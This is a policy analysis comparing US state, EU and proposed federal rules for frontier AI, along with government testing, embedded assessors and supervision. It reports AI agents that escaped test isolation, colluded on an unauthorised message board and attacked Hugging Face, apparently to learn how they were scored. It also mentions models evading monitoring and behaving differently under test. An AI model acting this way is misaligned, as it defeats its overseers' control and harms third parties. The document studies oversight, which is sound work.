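These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it two to 15 days to make an initial report, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million in Europe for an offence that carries a maximum fine of $1 million in California. The Commission has oversight as well as insight because it can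 also restrict or withdraw a model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Notice before release | None | None | None | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
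| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | No separate filing |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
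| Can officials block a model? | No | No | No | Yes |

### What a state can do about a risk it learns of

If a developer reported to California in a quarterly summary that a model it uses internally had learned to switch off the software that monitors it, the Office of Emergency Services could warn other agencies and prepare for trouble. It could also ask the company to stop using the model, but the company could refuse, because SB 53 gives the office no power to order a pause or a safeguard, or even to demand more detail. New York's office could write a rule requiring more detail from developers in future, but it couldn't order a pause either.

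The attorney general can sue for breach of the framework in one case, where the company committed in its framework not to use a model that has evaded monitoring and then used it anyway. The state can therefore penalise some dangerous conduct, as well as silence and lies. But the company wrote the commitment, and it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In the terms that Hood and colleagues used for regulation, the state gathers the information, the company sets the standard, and the state has a weak means of holding the company to it. Even for a company that barely counts as large, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

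The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls them "frontier-AI oversight legislation". But in all three states the developer still decides whether to release a model.

Officials may have other powers. Police who learn within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life can investigate a crime or clear a building, as they could if the danger came from a gas leak. These powers suit an emergency that has already begun, but they are of little use against a model that might cause one next year.

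### The first year in California

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force during 2026, and official evidence about it is scarce. Starting on 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents developers have disclosed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The best early evidence is an incident that the law missed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. It has four parts:

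- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face hack killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the last part requires no physical harm. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and it applies only if the behaviour makes a catastrophe materially more likely, which the developer that would have to report is the first to judge. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack.

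European law may not have covered the incident either. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, compared the incident with the act's definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure, and nothing on the public record points to a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. That left serious harm to property, which the act appears to limit to physical objects. LawAI adds that the European Commission has recognised in its guidelines that the definition fits frontier models poorly, because legislators wrote it for finished AI systems.

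Two legislatures, working separately, had defined incidents by the damage they cause. A near miss does no damage, but it is often the most useful event for a regulator to hear about, because there is still time to prevent the real accident. By contrast, three of the four reporting triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and companies would have 72 hours to file.

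OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California had then required reporting for less than a year. In November, the governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

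Supporters of SB 53 hoped for roughly this sequence, although they may not have expected it so soon. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence for later laws. They want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, to build up the field of independent evaluation, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat much of the law as unfinished, since officials still have to decide how much detail a framework needs and how to sort incident reports.

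The evidence comes from people whose closeness to the subject gives them expertise, and also reasons to hope that the law succeeds. Since doing the work, one of the writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The objections

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state AI policies it considers bad. Reporting takes staff time, but the direct costs look modest. The state laws apply to a handful of companies, most of the work falls on those earning more than $500 million a year, and companies can meet the publication duty with documents they already release alongside new models. The Illinois audits will cost more.

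Another drawback of short deadlines is that the engineers who understand an incident well enough to describe it also have to contain it. The states deal with this by asking for only a "short and plain statement" at first and letting the company amend it.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a full account of how a company tests a model, and what the tests found, could help a competitor or a hacker. The states therefore allow redactions, grant exemptions from public records laws and limit who may read the files. These measures address the companies' concern but make bad reports harder to detect, because an outsider reading a redacted framework cannot tell whether a paragraph was removed to protect a valuable technique or to hide an embarrassing result. In Illinois, an auditor will be able to check this, at least for the published documents.

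Another objection is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The same year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement for online businesses to write reports on how their products might harm children. California pointed out that those reports were confidential, but the court replied that the state had not explained why confidentiality would make the First Amendment irrelevant to a duty to write them. A developer could make the same First Amendment argument against the quarterly summaries.

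Defenders of reporting laws can cite the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, which makes it easier for governments to require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their own products or services. The date of an incident and the number of operations in a training run are facts of this kind. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion on which experts disagree. Incident reports therefore look easier to defend than risk assessments, although letting developers choose their own methods and thresholds helps the states defend the assessments.

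Critics of the 2023 executive order also questioned its use of the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote the act to secure enough steel and weapons in wartime, and critics argued that the order stretched this purpose by requiring regular safety reports on commercial products the government might never buy. Defenders replied that the act covers the protection of critical infrastructure, which a capable model could help someone attack, and that asking companies for information is one of the mildest things it permits. Trump's revocation of the order ended the dispute in practice. It also showed the order's greater weakness, which was that a duty one president creates alone can end on the day another takes office. State reporting laws don't have either problem because legislatures passed them in the usual way.

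When several states legislate, developers can face different rules in each. A *Washington Examiner* column, *The high price of regulating AI*, called this regulatory fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, as an example of how New York departed from California. Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House had issued an order against state AI laws, threatening lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

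For frontier models, though, the state laws are fairly uniform. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in February that New York had harmonised its law with California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard. The laws' definitions match almost word for word. A company that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours will meet all three general deadlines, so the difference Wiley pointed out matters little. Contradictory rules would be much worse, and California's new safety standards could introduce some. Definitions are a likely source of trouble, because small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns.

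In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would require reports much like those in California and New York, LawAI found, and give CAISI $100 million a year and the job of running a system of private auditors. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as their own, California, New York and Illinois can let a developer follow it instead, although New York would still require copies of the incident reports and Illinois would still require audits.

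The most serious objection to these laws is that companies could obey them and reveal very little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

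Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more hopeful. Companies have to update their frameworks every year, send summaries every quarter and report incidents as they happen, so officials can compare each filing with the last and notice when a company's account changes, which a single disclosure wouldn't allow. But the article goes too far when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Legislators mentioned "due care" only in the statement of purpose at the start of SB 53. The binding sections require a company to follow its own framework, however modest that may be.

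SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise "any assessment" it has made of the risks from using its models internally, but sets no minimum for what the assessment must test or how long the summary must be. A developer that ran a shallow test and truthfully summarised it in a paragraph would probably comply.

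## Government testing and resident assessors

An official who reads a truthful summary of a shallow test can't tell what a deeper one would have found. A government that tests the model itself can choose the questions, ask several companies' models the same ones, and bring in specialists a developer may lack, such as the people who defend the state's networks. It can also check whether a company has understated or exaggerated how dangerous its model is.

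CAISI handles government testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, handles it in Britain. Since September 2026, private organisations have gone further by agreeing with developers to place their own staff inside the companies. It is unclear how much of what those staff learn will reach a government.

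### From agreement to findings

The government tests models before release only if the developer consents. The Trump administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models, which may give officials up to 30 days with a model before its release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Leading developers take part, and Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers, what a company must hand over or what officials do about a bad result.

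The next step is to settle which version of the model the testers get. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, and launch candidates. It listed the American and British institutes among the bodies it worked with. An early copy gives testers more time, but it may behave differently from the released model. Testers may also want a copy with its safeguards switched off, because a model's refusal to attack a network shows that the safeguard works but not whether the model could have carried out the attack.

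A written exam can measure what a model knows about computer security, but not whether it can carry out an attack from beginning to end. To test that, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build for a model to break into. In one range, "The Last Ones", a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

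Who sees the findings depends on the arrangement. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. That qualifier leaves much to OpenAI's judgement. AISI also publishes results under its own name, as it did in December 2026.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its most demanding range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, to see whether a model could discover a route that the builders had not intended (AISI, 2026, *Cyber Testing of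 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*).

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company separates its corporate, management and research systems, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave the models only that objective. All three models came from OpenAI, and AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled.

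| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. The gap between the two newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is far too wide to be luck. As recently as April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a small and weakly defended network. The two Astra models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen in its ranges before, forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools.

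All twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 at the median price. The expensive part of the test was the five months of skilled work on the network, which the models beat the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI can't use a range to rank new models if they all solve it, so it will have to keep building harder ones for as long as the models keep improving.

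AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world. The models therefore skipped a stage that a real intruder would probably have had to complete, so the result is weak evidence of how well the outer defences would have held. The error affects the comparison between models less, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty router and failed anyway.

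The result was still useful to the British government. It confirmed OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which OpenAI says calls for stronger safeguards. It also gave the NCSC grounds to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The NCSC needed no power over OpenAI to do this, because it was advising the potential victims of attacks.

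The test left much unknown. Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to intruders. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The simulated company also had neither the cloud services that most real organisations rely on nor the fallible employees that all of them have. Some of these differences made the models' task easier, and others may have made it harder. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may matter more than what they do alone. Because the models' safeguards were off, the test shows what could happen if someone got round them or stole the model, not how well the safeguards work.

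The schedule was also tight. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. If the test had revealed something OpenAI did not already know, the company would have had to address it within days or delay the launch. AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models in future. Until it does, the government has a careful measurement of OpenAI's models but no comparable figure for other companies' models.

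### What the logs showed about Hugging Face

Testing a finished model shortly before launch has a deeper limitation, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It gives three reasons why such tests miss serious risks:

- Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release.
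- The danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Apollo's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of them found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and spent several days attacking Hugging Face. This happened during development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

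OpenAI afterwards let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third was a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They relied mainly on the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

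In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 transcripts contained evidence that the agent had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the episode for a general audience, adds that in at least twenty transcripts an agent asked itself whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating. In three, an agent considered warning a human. METR looked for agents that had tried to do so and found none.

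A government reading a typical incident report would have learned only that agents had escaped from a test and attacked a company. The logs made it possible to distinguish between explanations that call for different remedies. If one agent had found a hole in the isolation and the rest had run into it by chance, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by closing the hole. But hundreds of agents coordinated, and some questioned what they were doing and carried on, which suggests there was also a fault in how the company trained and supervised them.

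Logs have limits as evidence. The investigators had data on only 1,206 of the thousands of agents that OpenAI had tested. An agent's written reasoning may not be the cause of its behaviour. Six days is also a short time to read 1,200 transcripts, let alone interview the people who ran the test.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR had already tried a broader assessment, though it covered only one month. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside each company. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

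In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators could then check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not other developers did.

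Anthropic announced the terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees would have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

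Altman had promised employee-like access to OpenAI in September too. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developer, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
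- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation are any good.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the job looks a lot like contract work.

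Terms differ sharply between the two companies, and between assessors within OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
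| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages it | Freely with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Not in the published terms |
| Publication | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

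Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. In return for accepting these limits, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a similar right to explain the conditions of its work is essential. Such disclosure is a safeguard because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld the monitoring records, for example, can discount the conclusions that depended on them.

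The restriction on conversations may do more damage than the redactions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer worried about a shortcut in testing is unlikely to raise it on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

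OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first point is fair, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, which will be hard to achieve if developers supply much of the money.

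### How far the knowledge travels

In 2023, Altman wanted government auditors in OpenAI's buildings. The assessors who have now arrived work for private organisations, and officials learn what they find mainly through published reports. These reports have some influence. NPR found that a METR report in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. But officials who rely on published reports see them only when everyone else does, after the company has made redactions.

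Governments may also miss the findings they most need, those about models that companies use only internally. Transluce will examine at least one such model at OpenAI but cannot publish anything about it. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms don't list any government as a recipient. Governments have few other ways to learn about such a model, because it is not on sale and a pre-release review may be months away.

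The AI policy writer Anton Leicht wants to connect the assessors to the state. He argues that AI now moves faster than governments can follow, and that a government caught by surprise will either do nothing or overreact, for example by sending in an intelligence agency. He proposes that the US government back outside evaluators, who would investigate incidents at officials' request. A few of them would also work inside each developer permanently, where they would read the internal chat, inspect logs, question executives and stay in direct contact with officials who could step in. Leicht wants them to watch the whole company because many of the most dangerous decisions are about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test.

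Leicht has several reasons for giving this job to private bodies, even though the aim is to inform the government. He thinks the government lacks the expertise, and although he considers CAISI's staff talented, he doubts that the administration fully trusts an agency caught up in the Commerce Department's politics. Several departments are competing to run AI policy, so expertise built up in one could be wasted if another wins, whereas outside evaluators could work for whichever department wins. Evaluators also know the companies' culture, and Leicht expects that engineers would go quiet around an official from the National Security Agency. Finally, he objects in principle to stationing officials permanently in private companies, which he compares to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

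Under this plan, the assessors could not order a company to do anything. The government would have to act on what they told it, and Leicht imagines a senior official telephoning a chief executive to ask the company to admit investigators or change course. He thinks companies would comply because they don't want trouble with the White House. He calls this arrangement objectionable and would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. The proposal would therefore give the government better insight and some informal influence, although Leicht describes it as oversight. The amount of influence would depend on who was in office and how much a company feared them.

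Leicht thinks evaluators' rapport with AI companies makes them useful, but others see it as a reason not to trust them. Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that independence rules for accountants would probably bar people with such ties from an audit.

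Leicht accepts the danger but thinks a government mandate would reduce it, since evaluators who don't need the company's goodwill to stay can be more critical. That seems right about access, but a mandate does less about friendships or about assessors who hope to work for a developer one day. Rotating the staff would help, but it requires enough qualified people. Leicht considers METR the only organisation close to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo some way behind. He also admits that the government would have to supervise the evaluators, which requires some of the expertise it lacks.

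### Access that depends on an invitation

Voluntary access has achieved things that the reporting laws have not. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's invitation to METR led to a detailed public account by 26 August, the month after the break-in. No state reporting law entitles officials to a copy of a model with its safeguards off, but AISI got one by agreement. Mowshowitz says that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything in the November assessments.

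A company can withdraw its invitation to assessors, however, and Gyges's central objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Expelling the assessors would be embarrassing, and signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a developer could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and still keep that pledge. OpenAI's assessors have less to lose from expulsion because their agreements expire within months anyway. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be reporting on a company from which it hopes to get better access.

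Companies can also narrow their promises, as OpenAI did. Altman offered employee-like access in September, when the Hugging Face attack was still recent. By November, OpenAI had narrowed the offer to a set of limited projects with approved contacts. No official had the standing to object, because Altman had made the promise to the public and not to a regulator.

Delay is harder to detect, because it can look like ordinary caution. OpenAI's principles for assessors give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers also wait, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. This delay would not harm a government if its officials received the finding in confidence on the same day as the company, but the terms Transluce has published do not provide for that.

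## What oversight adds: supervision, approval and the power to stop

Oversight gives officials the authority to make a company fix a serious flaw in an unreleased model. An assessor without that authority can only tell the company, and perhaps the public, about the flaw. The powers in oversight laws and proposals range from fining a company for breaking its own safety plan to ordering that a model be switched off.

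How much an oversight power achieves depends heavily on whether the government has to show that a model is dangerous or the developer has to show that it is safe. It also depends on what happens if the government is slow, because a developer can release a model to the public within weeks of finishing it.

| Power, roughly from weakest to strongest | Who has to prove something? | What if the government is slow? |
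|---|---|---|
| Fines for breaking one's own safety plan | The government, in court | The model stays in use, though fines may mount up |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | Nobody, because the result doesn't decide anything | The developer can release the model untested |
| Required changes | The government | The model stays as it is |
| Supervision | It depends on the law, but a company usually has to satisfy a doubtful supervisor | Release goes ahead unless the supervisor has ordered a delay |
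| Licensing of release | The developer | The model stays inside the company |
| Licensing of training | The developer | Training doesn't start |
| Orders to halt or withdraw | The government | The model stays in use |

The ranking is rough because the government can order a halt at any stage of a model's development but has to act to do so, while a licensing rule restricts the developer even if the government does nothing.

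### Enforcing a company's own plan

California, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. The proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it would count each day of a continuing violation separately. A company that ignored its framework for 60 days could owe $60 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply.

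The attorney general would have to bring the case and prove the breach, and the model could stay in use in the meantime. As under the state laws, a company with a modest framework would also have little to breach. The bill tries to address this by requiring the largest developers, roughly five companies, to hire a government-licensed private organisation to judge whether their frameworks are adequate.

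### Compulsory testing without a veto

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Khan went through it provision by provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. CAISI would have a legal deadline, and if it ran out of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal would make insight compulsory, but the only oversight it would add is the wait before release.

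Khan's main criticism is that the test binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. Suppose each evaluation takes a month and CAISI has enough people to run three at once, or 36 a year. If five developers each produced one version a month that needed testing, 24 of the year's 60 versions would go out untested, and the number would rise if developers released versions more often. OpenAI's blueprint would exempt minor updates, which would reduce the number of evaluations, but someone would have to decide which updates were minor before they were tested.

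More money would help, but Khan doubts that computing power is the main constraint, because running tests takes much less of it than training a model. CAISI would have more trouble hiring experts whom AI companies also want and setting up computers that can handle classified information. The blueprint also delays the requirement until CAISI has enough expertise, so the government would never have to start testing if it didn't build up the agency.

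Khan suggests either funding CAISI to keep pace or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline, which would make the developer wait a little longer. The extension seems the better safeguard because it would still work in a year when Congress cut the budget. It would need a firm limit, or CAISI could turn it into an indefinite veto by never finishing.

If CAISI finished on time and found something alarming, the developer could still release the model. It would risk embarrassment when the findings came out, and lawsuits if the model later did severe harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents federal testing as a way to prevent harm, but testing does so only if the developer acts on the results. Khan acknowledges that the design avoids putting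 a single government censor between a company and the public.

### Required changes and the European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act lets officials tell a developer what to fix. The European Commission holds this power and exercises it through its AI Office. For general-purpose models, the act provides three main powers:

- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance.
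- **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

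The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the European market before developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

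Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it is up to officials to intervene. They can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and Europeans can go on using the model during the evaluation. The AI Office also has to know that there is something to evaluate, which is why LawAI considers the duty to report serious incidents particularly valuable for enforcement.

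### Supervision

The AI Office can investigate a company when it has a reason to, whereas a supervisor monitors a company continuously, whether or not anything seems wrong. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should oversee frontier developers this way, as they already do with banks.

Supervision, as he defines it, combines access to non-public information with discretion. Supervisors can read internal documents, attend meetings and question employees at any level, and they can use their own judgement about when and how to step in. A bank supervisor, for example, may give informal advice, require the bank to change how it does business or delay a new product.

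For AI, Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would file regular reports, and supervisors would follow up on anything that concerned them. At first, supervisors might mainly pass on good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's licence. They could also stagger releases so that institutions that public safety depends on have time to prepare.

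He argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that many of the worst risks are still speculative, so strict rules now might sacrifice real benefits to prevent imaginary harms. But a government that waits for proof may lack the information and staff to respond when it comes. Supervision lets officials learn about the technology first and tighten control later, without needing a new law each time. They would also see models that a company uses only internally. Companies have a reason to cooperate because they know that openness may earn them lighter treatment.

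This plan depends on supervisors' discretion. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, explains that companies can learn to satisfy a predictable set of reports while ignoring their purpose. A supervisor who can ask about anything is harder to prepare for. But somebody has to choose what to ask about, and supervisors who can't impose consequences might become "well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure".

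The same discretion makes supervisors hard to hold to account. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills acknowledges that supervisors have real power and sometimes limited accountability. A company can appeal against a written order, but it is much harder to appeal against a supervisor's remark that next month might be a better time for a release, particularly if the company will need that supervisor's goodwill later. A supervisor could hold back a company that the government disliked, or go easy on one that it favoured, and outsiders might never find out.

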